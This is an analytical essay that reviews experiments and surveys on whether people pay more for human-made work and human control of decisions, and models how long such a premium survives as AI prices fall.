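Imas's case for human work relies partly on the idea that people want things more when others want them and can't have them. Imas and Madarász (2023) model this in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*. In their model, an object's value to a buyer is her own enjoyment of it plus a fraction of how much more someone who can't have it would have enjoyed it. Suppose she would get $4 of enjoyment from a print, and someone who can't have one would get $7. If the fraction is a half, the print is worth $5.50 to her, which is her own $4 plus half of the $3 difference.

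In their first experiment, groups of four to eight people could buy a custom T-shirt. In some groups, the experimenter first rolled a die to pick one to three people who wouldn't be allowed to buy. The median amount the others would pay was $5, compared with $2.50 in groups where everyone could buy. Imas says in his essay that willingness to pay "roughly doubled." The median did, but the average rose by nearly 50%.

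The effect also appeared in auctions. When the experimenter barred two people at random from a group of six, the remaining four bid nearly 60% more for the shirt on average than people in groups where all six could bid, even though they had fewer rivals. Most of the effect disappeared when the experimenter instead barred those who wanted the shirt least.

Imas and Madarász then sold prints online of a painting by one of them. They asked 100 people what they would pay if everyone could buy a print, and what they would pay if only 60 of them, chosen at random, could. The median was $4 in the first case and $6 in the second. In another experiment, up to three other people risked losing the chance to buy. Participants who knew that these people wanted the print at least as much as they did bid $3.67 on average when one person was at risk and 68 cents more when all three were. Participants who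 knew that the others wanted it less didn't raise their bids. So people weren't just assuming that a rare print must be good. They weren't showing off to the others either, since everyone was anonymous.

Among participants whose rivals were at least as keen as they were, about half bid more as the number of people at risk of being shut out rose, and a fifth bid less. So the desire for exclusivity is common, but some people seem to dislike shutting others out.

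None of these experiments compared human work with a machine's. A company can make a machine-made product exclusive by selling fewer than people want to buy. Imas and Madarász mention the phone maker OnePlus, which invited people to register their interest in a new phone and then let a few of them, chosen at random, buy it. Exclusivity helps human workers only if buyers think human-made products are more exclusive than machine-made ones.

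In Imas and Mandel's art auctions, some people bid on a print that was the only copy, and others bid on one of many copies. Imas reports that being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made work but only 21% to the value of AI-made work. He thinks people see anything an AI makes as easy to reproduce, however few copies there are.

The 44% and 21% figures measure how much exclusivity adds to the value of human-made and AI-made art, so they don't show which kind people would pay more for. Suppose people would pay $10 for an ordinary copy of either print. The only copy would then be worth $14.40 if a human made it and $12.10 if an AI did. Buyers would pay 19% more for the human's print if it was unique, and nothing extra if it wasn't. But if they liked the AI's print better and would pay $12 for an ordinary copy, the only copy would be worth $14.52, slightly more than the human's.

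The result also matters less for goods that people don't expect to be unique. Imas himself discusses Armani, which puts a lot of handwork into its expensive suits but makes its ready-to-wear clothes with industrial machines. People still pay for the name on the ready-to-wear clothes.

### Tattoos, posters and glasses

People may care more about whether a person made something when they buy it to express themselves. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2021), in *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts*, asked students to imagine either getting a tattoo or having one removed. Either a person or a supervised robot could do the job, with identical results. On a scale from 1 (definitely the robot) to 6 (definitely the person), the average was 5.03 for getting a tattoo and 4.03 for removing one, so students leaned toward the person in both cases, but only slightly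 for removal.

In another experiment, participants imagined they were doctors choosing between two posters of a skull, some to decorate their office and others to explain anatomy to patients. The researchers said that a human had designed one poster and an algorithm the other, and switched the labels for half the participants. Switching the labels changed ratings by about 2.1 points on a 7-point scale when the poster was for decoration, and by about 1.1 points when it was for teaching.

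Machines printed both posters, so participants cared about who had made the creative choices rather than who had physically produced the poster. Although those choices were only about how to draw a skull, this preference is closer to valuing human decisions than a preference for human baristas or pianists is.

Granulo and colleagues think people want human work in these cases because they want something unique and expect machines to make identical copies. In a repeat of the experiment with drawings, people who liked to own unusual things preferred the human's work much more strongly for decoration than for teaching. Among people who cared little about being different, the strength of this preference did not clearly depend on the use.

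The researchers found a similar pattern with glasses. Participants preferred human labor for frames, averaging 4.47 on a 6-point scale, but were roughly indifferent for lenses, at 3.69. They also wanted their frames to be more unusual than their lenses, which statistically explained part of the difference, while a wish for high quality or for something made with love did not. Participants may not have minded a robot making the lenses because they cared about precision, but the researchers didn't measure that.

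The purchases were all hypothetical, and the glasses cost the same whoever made them. The ratings therefore suggest where people care most about human work, but not how much extra they would pay for it. Generative AI may also weaken the appeal of uniqueness, since it can draw a different skull for every doctor. Granulo and colleagues suggest that people might accept machines more readily if the machines made one-off designs. If Imas is right, though, people may see an AI's drawing as a copy even when no other exists.

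### What buyers are paying for

A popular explanation is that people admire the effort behind human work. ECU's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) describes a study in which consumers valued human-made art more, and suggests that they appreciated the effort and intention behind it. In the first game-market study, customers had just designed games themselves and knew how much work it took, but they didn't pay more for human design.

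The human designers put little effort into each game, however. Amateurs wrote about 60 words of instructions per game and professionals 89, while the AI's single message averaged 235. People might respond differently to a painting that took a year. Customers also weren't trying to reward the designer. In the second group, some customers knew that the designer would receive whatever they said her game was worth, and this didn't change what they would pay.

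A buyer who assumes that humans make better art will pay more for human art even if she doesn't care about the artist, so a higher price can reflect expected quality rather than a love of human work. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), thousands of people judged the same 50 pictures. For every picture, people who chose it as a favorite were far more likely than others to think a human had made it. Yet AI had made slightly more of the favorites than chance would predict. People who disliked AI art were even more likely to believe that a human had made their favorites.

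If people assume that good art must be made by humans, they may also infer that a work is good from the fact that a human made it. This would help explain why customers in the game market paid no clear premium for human-designed games. They had already tried each game, so they could judge whether it was fun without knowing who had designed it. In Antoniou's model, any remaining gap should then have come mostly from taste.

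But buyers can also see a picture before they judge it, and labels still affect their opinion of it. Columbia Business School describes a set of experiments in which half the images were lesser-known works by artists such as Paul Gauguin and Andy Warhol, and half were AI imitations of their styles. Participants generally couldn't tell which were which. Perhaps pictures are harder to judge than games, so people rely on the artist's reputation instead. Or perhaps people value a picture partly as something a person wanted to express, but don't think of a game that way when they play it for a minute.

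Labeling work as human-made can also raise people's opinion of it without lowering their opinion of AI. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, by Yunhao Zhang and a colleague, studied persuasive writing by people, by AI and by both together. According to MIT Sloan's summary, people who knew the source favored human work but had no aversion to AI work. A company might therefore gain by advertising its human designers even if its customers didn't dislike AI work. But people can rate a text highly without spending any money, so customers may not pay more for the work they favor.

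Some buyers may want contact with a person. The game designers never met their customers, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that customers might prefer human work if they and the designers knew each other. Contact is unlikely to explain why participants wanted a human more for getting a tattoo than for removing one, since both involve someone working on your skin. It could explain why they leaned toward a human even for removal, although they might also have been nervous about a robot using a laser.

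### Art, advice and care

The table compares these results with bids for stock forecasts in the earlier experiment by Hanaki and colleagues. Only the results for games and forecasts show how much buyers would pay for human work compared with a machine's. The rows also use different scales, so a bigger number doesn't mean a stronger preference.

| What people were choosing | What the researchers compared | Result |
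|---|---|---|
| Computer games | AI's price advantage when customers didn't know the designer, and when they did | 6.8 cents and 6.0 cents |
| Art prints | Value added by being the only copy, for human-made and AI-made work | 44% and 21% |
| Skull posters | Effect of switching the labels, for decoration and for teaching | 2.1 and 1.1 points on a 7-point scale |
| Glasses | Preference for human labor, for frames and for lenses | 4.5 and 3.7 on a 6-point scale |
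| Tattoos | Preference for a human, for getting one and for removing one | 5.0 and 4.0 on a 6-point scale |
| Stock forecasts | Bids for an algorithm's advice and for professional analysts' | Higher for the algorithm |

The preference seems strongest for things people use to express themselves and weakest where they mainly want a result. Savers don't usually choose investment plans to express themselves, so it makes sense that people bid more for the algorithm's forecasts than for the analysts'.

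Imas extends his argument from art to teachers, nurses and therapists, but the experiments he relies on measured what people would pay for T-shirts and art prints. Exclusivity could matter in teaching, since some parents compete for places at selective schools and may value a famous tutor more because other families can't hire her. It is a less plausible explanation for nursing, since a patient in pain probably doesn't value her nurse more because other patients can't have one.

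In care and therapy, people are more likely to pay for contact with another person. An artist can finish a print long before anyone buys it, but a therapist has to be there for every session, and her patient may want to feel that she understands him. The experiments with games and prints didn't measure how much patients value this. As with Vanguard's advisers, people who pay more for contact may not be paying for a human to make the decisions.

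In law, a client may pay more for a human lawyer because she expects better advice or wants somebody beside her in court. But a defendant can't pay extra for a human judge, however much he wants one.

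## Whether people act on the preference they state

People can sincerely say they prefer human work and still not pay more for it. Abel and Johnson (2025) tested this in *AI Bias for Creative Writing* by asking readers what they thought of a story and what they would give up to finish it.

Abel and Johnson had the 654 American participants read the first half of a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. The language model GPT-4 had written it in the style of the author Jason Brown. The researchers told half the participants that an AI had written the story and let the others believe Brown had. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would pay to read the ending, and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend copying out text for it. As in the computer game market, the researchers drew the price at random.

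Readers who thought an AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, so a random reader who credited Brown would give it a higher rating than a random reader who credited AI about 58% of the time. But the two groups would give up almost the same amount of money or work to finish it. Their averages differed by 0.2 cents (1.1%) and about two seconds of work (1.7%). The AI group also spent around 2% less time reading. The differences in money, work and reading time could all easily be due to chance.

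Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for a human's writing, and 1.5% for an AI's. Most of the first group said human writing was more meaningful, and nearly two-thirds said they cared about writers' livelihoods. Those in the first group who thought an AI had written the story rated it half a standard deviation lower than those who credited Brown, but offered about as much for the ending. In a summary of the experiment, Abel and Johnson conclude that many people "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are."

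That may be a little harsh. On average, people who rated the story one standard deviation higher would pay 4.8 cents more for the ending. If the AI label affected payment only by lowering ratings, it should have reduced the price by about 1.3 cents, which is too little for the experiment to detect reliably. So the results rule out a large premium for human writing, but not one of a cent or two on an average price of about 18 cents.

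The readers were also halfway through the story and may have wanted to know how it ended, whoever wrote it. Someone who dislikes AI writing might never have started. Each reader had only one story, so nobody had to choose between one by a human and one by a machine.

### Surveys about the final word

Surveys suggest that many people want a human to check what AI does. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults about eight healthcare tasks. For translating what a patient says, 26% would let AI work alone, 52% wanted a human to do a final review, and 12% wanted no AI at all. For deciding insurance claims, only 5% would let AI work alone, and 46% wanted no AI at all.

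The same survey bears on the skeptics' claim that people care only about whether decisions are good. 60% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI in their own diagnosis or treatment, but only 36% expected such uses to make patients' health worse. So at least 24% were uncomfortable without expecting worse health. Some may have been thinking of other harms, since about half expected AI to damage patients' relationships with doctors, and about half expected it to make health information less secure.

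Outside healthcare, Wheeler and colleagues found that people were more interested in handing over whole tasks. In 41% of the 2,601 ratings, people wanted AI to do a lot or all of the task, and in 16% they wanted it to do none. People who wanted at least some help then described how the AI should work. One wanted it to find an appointment time but ask for approval before confirming it.

However, only 8.8% of the usable descriptions in Wheeler and colleagues' study explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override what the AI did. In Yam and colleagues' study, 52% wanted a human to review medical translations. The tasks and the people differed, and 62% of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents already had a positive attitude to AI. The form of the question probably mattered too, because Yam and colleagues offered human review as an answer, while Wheeler and colleagues left people to think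 of it themselves. Some may have taken it for granted, and others may like having a final say but not think of it unless somebody suggests it.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked what people would pay, but only for an automated version of the task. The medians were $10 for a single use and $5 a month, and in nearly 30% of answers, people said they would pay nothing. These figures don't measure what people would pay to keep a human, although the table suggests they do.

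| Area of life | Wanted AI to do none of the task | Wanted AI to do all of it | Median payment for a single use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% | $5 |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% | $10 |
| Mental health | 31.8% | 10.0% | $5 |

People were much keener to automate travel tasks than mental health support, but the median amount they offered to pay was the same for both. They may have offered little for travel because free websites are available, and little for mental health support because they wanted a human therapist. To measure how much people value human involvement, researchers would have to ask how much more they would pay for a version in which a person does or approves the work.

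Workers have mixed feelings about automation too. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks. Workers favored automating 46.1% of the tasks, even after considering job losses and how much they enjoyed the work. They mostly wanted to get rid of repetitive, low-value tasks. According to Wheeler and colleagues' account of the study, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary.

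Workers usually don't get to choose which of their decisions are automated. An accountant may want to keep approving invoices, but her employer decides whether she does. Her preference affects the outcome only if ignoring it would hurt the employer, perhaps because she would quit or ask for higher pay.

Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* reports that a majority of Americans believe they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which a majority wanted more control. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of adults are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

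Meanwhile, Americans are using AI more. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* found that 49% of adults said they used chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, although Pew changed the wording of the question. One in five used them for medical advice. A poll by the health research organization KFF, reported in WHIO's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, found that 29% sought health information from AI at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024.

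These people aren't necessarily contradicting themselves. Someone can ask a chatbot about her symptoms and still leave the diagnosis to her doctor. She can also find the chatbot useful and want the government to restrict how insurers use AI.

### Customers at a savings bank

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people acted differently when they knew a human was involved. The participants were 130 customers at two branches of a German savings bank. They received €100 for each of ten real personal loans and chose whether to invest it, first on their own and again after seeing advice. The researchers paid out one randomly chosen decision for at least a tenth of the participants.

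Some customers received advice from an AI alone, and others from a banker who had seen the AI's risk estimate and had the final say over the advice. On the four loans for which both groups received identical advice, customers' final decisions matched it 79% of the time with a banker involved and 68% without one. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for differences in the advice and the customers. It was about 21 points for the riskier loans and 9 points for the safer ones, though the latter was not statistically significant.

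Customers had little reason to think the banker improved on the AI. A third group wasn't told that the banker had used an AI and followed her advice about as often, so customers weren't simply impressed by the combination of the two. In a later online experiment with 87 people, Yang and colleagues gave everyone the same advice and told them it was right about 70% of the time. People still followed it somewhat more often when a banker was involved. The researchers think the banker mainly made people feel more comfortable about a risky decision.

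So a human's involvement can change what people do with real money, even though it made little difference in Abel and Johnson's experiment. But the bank's customers didn't choose the banker or pay for her. A customer might follow her advice but refuse to pay €5 for it. Her involvement also made customers more willing to follow somebody else's judgment, which isn't the same as wanting to keep a decision for themselves.

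The bankers in this experiment had real control, and their recommendations differed from the AI's 30% of the time even after they saw its risk estimates. But customers couldn't see how much the banker had contributed. If the banker's presence is what reassures them, a bank might get much the same response by having bankers approve whatever the AI recommends.

Human advice doesn't always have this effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed it with ChatGPT first, and others with another participant. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how they divided the money. The human advisers were strangers without special expertise, so people may have had less reason to listen to them than to a banker.

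### Choosing a human and paying for one

A field test of the premium would let customers choose between a human and a machine at different prices. There is little evidence of this kind, partly because companies often make the choice for their customers. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) compares an AI sales agent with 59 live-chat workers on 20 commercial websites. The AI told visitors that it was an AI, so they could react by leaving, but they could not choose a human instead.

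Because the AI was expected to cost far less per conversation, the researchers decided in advance to count it as good enough if they could be confident that it converted no more than 10% fewer visitors into buyers than human staff did. Suppose human staff would make 100 sales and the AI makes 95. A few customers may have left because they wanted a human, but the website could still save money by replacing its staff, and everyone else would then get the AI too.

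Investors can choose between fully automated advice, which firms such as Wealthfront offer, and services that include human advisers, such as one sold by Vanguard. Yang and colleagues cite a Vanguard survey suggesting that AI-based advice had 23% of the market in 2022. However, the services also differ in their fees, investments and reputations, so we can't infer from their market shares how much customers value the human adviser.

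### Why people say more than they do

Economists use the term hypothetical bias for the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. A survey respondent can say she prefers a human doctor without thinking about the bill or a two-week wait for an appointment. She may also feel that wanting a human in charge is the responsible answer.

Schaap and Bosse's investment experiments fit this explanation, because having the final say no longer mattered significantly once the money was real, although it was only £1. Conlon and Schwardmann cite other evidence that people favor algorithms' recommendations when their choices are real rather than hypothetical.

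Convenience can also lead people to use an automated answer before they think about whether they'd prefer a human one. Someone might trust a doctor's opinion of a rash more than a chatbot's, but ask the chatbot at eleven at night because it answers in seconds. Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* describes Pew data in which people clicked on a traditional search result 8% of the time when an AI summary appeared, and 15% when it didn't. Some of this difference may be because summaries appear for questions that are easy to answer. But few people would look for a human-written page once they thought they had their answer.

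Shoppers in *First Impressions* (2026) clearly preferred other users' reviews to AI summaries. When they ranked three sources by how much each had helped them decide, from 1 (most helpful) to 3 (least), reviews averaged 1.33 and AI summaries 2.36. But a website can put the summary at the top of the page, where even shoppers who trust the reviews more are likely to read it first.

Surveys can also make people seem less attached to control than they are. Wheeler and colleagues warn that their respondents might change their minds after using a real AI agent. A traveler who says she would let an agent book everything might insist on approving each purchase after it books her a flight to the wrong airport.

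### When there is no human to choose

Observed behavior can be misleading too, because people often use a machine when they have no real alternative. Before the experiment in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a chatbot on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao sorted customers' inquiries, and human workers then dealt with them. Records of how many customers used that chatbot would not show how many liked it. A job applicant may likewise let software rank her résumé only because she wants the job.

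Emotional support is a harder case. In Pew's survey, 10% of American adults used chatbots for this. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) points out that some people may turn to AI because they are isolated or because nobody is available when they need help. Others have someone they could talk to but fear being judged or harming the relationship. Only the second group has chosen AI over a human, and their reason may last, even if they would prefer an ideal human listener to both the AI and the person they know.

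When people can pay for a human's involvement, their choices put a limit on how much they value it. Suppose a patient would like to ask a doctor about her rash, but the visit costs $150, so she asks a free chatbot. She evidently values the doctor's involvement, including any better advice, at less than $150, but it could still be worth $100 to her. If she can't see a doctor at any price, we can't infer even that limit from her use of the chatbot.

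### What to put into a delegation model

In a delegation model, the preference term is the value a person places on control for its own sake. The best evidence for it comes from real choices in which people know how well each option performs and can keep control of the decision at various prices.

Suppose 70 out of 100 customers tell an insurer that they would pay $5 to have a person decide their claims. The insurer then offers this for $5, and 30 pay. A year later it withdraws the offer, and software decides all 100 customers' claims. A model based on the survey would predict that 70 people would pay for a human decision, and one based on the later records would predict that nobody would. The best evidence is that 30 paid when they had the choice, though some of them may have done so because they hoped a person would approve more claims, not because they valued human control for its own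 sake.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give another reason to rely on choices. In their experiment, people conveyed their preferences to an AI more effectively by making choices than by writing instructions. Two choices predicted their preferences as well as a written prompt did. This was largely because people found it hard to put their preferences into words, which can be a problem even when they aren't trying to exaggerate.

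By this standard, the laboratory experiments in which people gave up expected earnings to decide for themselves are the best starting point, although the stakes were small. The bank experiment shows that human involvement affects behavior but doesn't measure how much people would pay for it. Surveys are more useful for identifying which decisions people care about most, such as insurance claims rather than translation, than for estimating how much they would pay.

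People might vote for human control that they wouldn't pay for as customers, so surveys may predict votes better than purchases. Many of the 46% who want no AI in insurance decisions may be objecting to what insurers do to everyone, and a customer can't buy a rule that binds every insurer. A voter also gives up very little by voting for such a rule, even if it would later raise her premiums.

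## Whether a limited premium can offset a growing cost advantage

In the quiz experiment, the average participant would give up between 8% and 15% of her expected earnings to bet on herself. The experiment measured this premium on one afternoon, with a partner who wasn't getting any better. If machines keep getting cheaper or more capable, refusing them costs more every year. Whether that cost eventually exceeds a limited premium depends on what limits the premium and on whether the machines' advantage has a limit too.

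The three cases below are illustrations, not forecasts. In each, people's preferences stay the same and only the machine's advantage grows.

### Case 1: paying a percentage more

Suppose a legal aid charity wants lawyers to decide which appeals it takes on, and will pay them up to 15% more than it would pay for software. At first the two cost the same. Then the ratio of the human price to the AI price grows at a continuous rate g. If p is the largest premium the charity will pay, it keeps its lawyers until:

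e^(gt) = 1 + p, which gives t = ln(1 + p)/g

When g is 10% a year, a 15% premium keeps the lawyers for 1.4 years and a 30% premium keeps them for 2.6. A 100% premium lasts 6.9 years and a 200% premium lasts 11. The ratio grows by a larger amount each year, so doubling the premium less than doubles the delay, and the ratio eventually exceeds any premium, however large.

The charity cares about the ratio of the two prices instead of the money saved because the ratio determines how many more appeals it could review with software. Suppose it has $100,000 and a lawyer's review costs $500, so it can review 200 appeals. Once software costs $50, the same money would pay for 2,000 reviews, and using lawyers means turning away 1,800 people. Every further fall in the software's price adds to that number. Case 1 fits buyers like this, who would spend whatever they saved on more of the same thing. A website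 that wants to check every comment its users post is in a similar position.

### Case 2: paying a fixed amount

The man who wants a person to rule on his pension request needs only one ruling. Suppose a human ruling costs $100 and he has to pay for it himself. An AI ruling also costs $100 at first, but its price falls toward zero.

| Price of an AI ruling | Human price divided by AI price | Money saved by choosing the AI |
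|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 | $0 |
| $10 | 10 | $90 |
| $1 | 100 | $99 |
| $0.01 | 10,000 | $99.99 |

The ratio has no limit, but he can never save more than $100. If having a human decide is worth $120 to him, he will pay for one even when the AI is free. If it is worth $60, he switches once the AI costs less than $40.

If someone will pay $120 more for a human ruling than for an AI ruling, that premium is 120% of the AI's price when the AI costs $100 and 12,000% when it costs $1. The percentage rises only because the AI's price has fallen, not because the person cares more about human rulings.

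Korting's experiment can't show whether Case 1 or Case 2 is right. She found that the premium for control behaved more like a percentage than a fixed sum, but she doubled the pay for the task and the price of extra time together, so the premium could have followed either. If people value control in proportion to what is at stake, cheaper AI gives them no reason to value control less. The man's pension would matter just as much to him if software could rule on it for a cent. Case 2 therefore seems to better describe important decisions that people face only occasionally, such as a medical diagnosis, a will or an appeal against an insurer.

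The outcome still depends on incomes and wages. Suppose the man values a human ruling at 0.2% of his $60,000 income, which is $120, and the ruling takes two hours of a caseworker's time at $50 an hour. If his income doubles and the caseworker's wage doesn't, he values the ruling at $240 and it still costs $100. If only the caseworker's wage doubles, the ruling costs $200 and he will give it up once the AI is cheap enough. If both double, his choice stays the same.

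According to Trammell's Forethought essay, full automation could raise human wages or drive them to zero. If wages rise, human decisions will become more expensive, and people whose incomes don't keep up will find them harder to afford. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to invest less in human skills once they think a machine will take over the task, so experienced caseworkers could become scarce and more expensive before the software is ready to replace them.

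A human decision can also take longer. The man can save at most $100 in fees, but if a human ruling takes six weeks and he needs the pension to pay his rent, waiting could cost him much more.

### Case 3: giving up part of the result

So far the human and the AI have made equally good decisions. Now suppose they cost the same, but the value of the AI's decisions grows at rate g relative to the human's. A person who insists on deciding for herself gives up a share of the result she could have had, and that share rises over time. If the most she will forgo is s, she keeps control until:

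1 − e^(−gt) = s, which gives t = −ln(1 − s)/g

At g = 10% a year, someone who will forgo 8% of the result keeps control for 0.8 years, and someone who will forgo 15% keeps it for 1.6 years. Even a person who would accept half the result hands over the decision after 6.9 years. Valuing control at a fixed amount of money could preserve it forever in Case 2, but not here, because the losses from keeping control grow without limit. If the saver's own choices would earn her $10,000 and she values making them at $400, she gives up control after about five months.

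The share of her money an investor gives up by keeping control depends on the period she considers. Suppose she has $100,000 and earns 5% a year, while an algorithm would earn 8%. Over any single year, choosing for herself costs her less than 3% of her final balance. Over 30 years, she ends up with about $432,000 instead of $1,006,000, a loss of 57%. If she is willing to give up as much as 8% of her final balance, she will keep control as long as she considers each year separately, but she will switch to the algorithm if she considers all 30 years together. A provider that wants her to switch therefore has a reason to show her the 30-year calculation.

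Many results also have a ceiling. Software can't be right more than 100% of the time, so a patient who insists on a doctor who is right 90% of the time gives up at most a tenth of the correct diagnoses. If she is willing to give up 15%, she never needs to switch, but if she is willing to give up only 8%, she switches when the software reaches about 98%. Case 3 is a much greater threat to human control where nobody knows of a ceiling, as in running a company, designing drugs or planning a war.

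### How published models treat the wish for control

Many formal models of delegation include no preference for human control. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), companies replace all the workers AI can substitute for once those workers' wage exceeds the price of AI. This is Case 1 with a premium of zero. The economy as a whole still changes gradually, because companies use both workers and AI over a range of AI productivity. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulates 100 people who delegate more as AI's lead over their own abilities widens and as their neighbors delegate. Their skills fade as they delegate, and only occasional crises, in which the AI becomes unavailable, force them to decide for themselves.

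Other models give people a reason to keep decisions for themselves, but that reason depends on results. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), a human takes over a project more readily after the AI has caused incidents and hands it back more readily after a period without them. In simulations, this switching scored better than leaving either the human or the AI in charge throughout. If the AI stopped causing incidents, this reason for taking over would disappear.

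*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models people who worry that an AI won't share their tastes. Part of the loss they expect from delegating grows with the square of how unusual their tastes are, so someone with tastes twice as unusual expects four times as much of this loss. People with unusual tastes therefore delegate less, but they have no reason to refuse to delegate to an AI that accurately predicts what they like.

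Two papers suggest ways to model a preference for control, and they lead to opposite conclusions. Both score decisions by their "loss," where zero is perfect. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) proposes that a person might adopt a machine only if its average loss is lower than hers by some factor. (The paper's sentence reverses the two losses, but that would describe someone who waits for the machine to get worse.) Suppose a patient will accept software only if it makes a third as many mistakes as her doctor, who is wrong 10% of the time. She switches when the software's error rate falls below 3.3%. If she demanded a hundredth as many mistakes, she would wait until the rate fell below 0.1%. A machine whose error rate keeps approaching zero will eventually meet any requirement of this kind.

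*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) adds a fixed cost instead. A person's skill is θ and the AI's is θa, both between 0 and 1, and she delegates more over time whenever:

(1 − θ)² > (1 − θa)² + λ

The left side is her own loss, and λ is the penalty added to the AI's loss when she uses it. If her skill is 0.6, her loss is 0.16, so even a perfect AI can't improve her result by more than that. A λ of 0.2 is therefore enough to keep her from drifting toward the AI. If the penalty multiplied the AI's loss instead, it would have no effect when the AI is perfect, because that loss would be zero.

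The two patients could easily be the same person. The doctor's 90% looks close to the software's 99.9% if she counts correct diagnoses, but the doctor makes a hundred times as many mistakes. Whether she still prefers the doctor may depend on which comparison a hospital shows her.

The added cost λ could represent a taste for control, but the paper suggests that it could also represent self-control, a reward for practice, or friction that an institution adds on purpose. The cost is meant to protect skill, which grows when people do a task themselves and can decline when they delegate it. If a person's skill falls from 0.6 to 0.4, her loss from doing the task herself rises to 0.36, and a λ of 0.2 no longer keeps her from delegating to a very good AI. But a larger λ can keep her practicing until she no longer needs the AI.

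In that model, even a limited preference can have a permanent effect, because it determines whether her skills improve or decline. This depends on the AI's skill staying constant while hers can keep rising toward perfection. Where AI is improving faster than people can learn, practice would narrow the gap only temporarily, if at all.

### What falling AI prices do and don't measure

How quickly Case 1 would play out depends on how fast AI is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) estimates how the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming changed between April 2024 and November 2025. Among models that no earlier model beat on both price and score, the cost fell by a factor of about 5 a year for science questions and 12 for competition mathematics. The estimate for programming was also about 5, but there was so little data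 that the cost might not have fallen at all. The cost fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On the science test, the yearly factor was 31 in the highest range of scores and 1.7 in the lowest.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and the price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%. The fall came entirely from better models entering at prices close to those of the models they surpassed, and Zhu's price index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026. The index covers the whole range of models on sale, while Gundlach and colleagues' main estimates follow the best deals. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of the research organization Epoch AI estimated that AI's price was falling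 by a factor of 13 a year.

The table shows how long a premium would last in Case 1 if the human price stayed the same and these were the prices of whole decisions.

| Yearly fall in the AI price | A 15% premium lasts | A 100% premium lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (Zhu) | 3.3 months | 16 months |
| Factor of 5 (Gundlach and colleagues, low end) | 1 month | 5 months |
| Factor of 13 (Epoch AI) | 3 weeks | 3 months |

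These delays are so short that the premium would hardly matter. But the cost of a decision also depends on how many tokens it takes, which can range from a few hundred to many millions. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that AI systems generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task as they did seven years ago, and that forecasts of AI capabilities tend to leave out cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to Ord, agrees that harder tasks often need more steps. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even though any given score keeps getting cheaper to reach.

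Researchers disagree about how the price of a completed task has changed. Zhu withdrew an earlier result on this because the data include only one measurement of each model's token use, taken in the summer of 2026, and can't distinguish a rise from a fall. Emberson and Roodman, whose work Zhu discusses, account for token use and estimate that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu can't test this estimate because Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Emberson and Roodman's analysis. The steep fall is therefore still the best estimate for work that AI could already do a year ago, but it is weak evidence about the price of decisions that only the newest models can handle.

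For those newer tasks, the price ratio may never be close to 1. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates that leading models cost roughly 3% as much as a human on tasks they complete half the time, and that this share hasn't risen as models have taken on longer tasks. If a human would charge $100, the AI costs about $3, so a buyer who thinks of the premium as a percentage would have to accept one of more than 3,200% to choose the human. People would then keep the work until the machine could do it, and buyers' preference for humans would let them keep it for almost no time after that.

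However, if the model fails half the time, a decision costs more than the $3 spent on the model. Suppose a person has to check each result for $20 and redo the failed ones for $100 each. The average cost is then $3 for the model, $20 for checking and $50 for redoing failures, or $73 in total. If the model becomes ten times cheaper to use, the total falls only to $70.30. If it instead succeeds 95% of the time, the total falls to $28. The cost of a decision may therefore change slowly while AI prices fall sharply, then drop suddenly when the AI becomes reliable enough for people to stop checking.

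### Who pays when a company keeps humans in charge

A person can spend her own money on human control for as long as she likes, but a company that competes for customers needs someone else to cover the expense. If a human claims handler costs an insurer $40 per claim and software would cost $2, either customers pay the other $38 through higher prices or the owners accept lower profits. The handlers could agree to work for less, but that would reduce the difference rather than cover it. If nobody covers the difference, the insurer loses money until it closes.

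Suppose the insurer has 500,000 customers and handles 250,000 claims a year. Human handlers then cost it an extra $9.5 million, or $19 per customer. If its rivals automate and cut their prices by $19, it has to persuade customers that human decisions are worth that much or take the money out of its profits. Its owners could afford that if they earn $20 million a year, but not if they earn $5 million. Even at $20 million, another investor could buy the company, replace the handlers and keep the savings. A family business, or an insurer owned by its policyholders, would find it easier to refuse such an offer.

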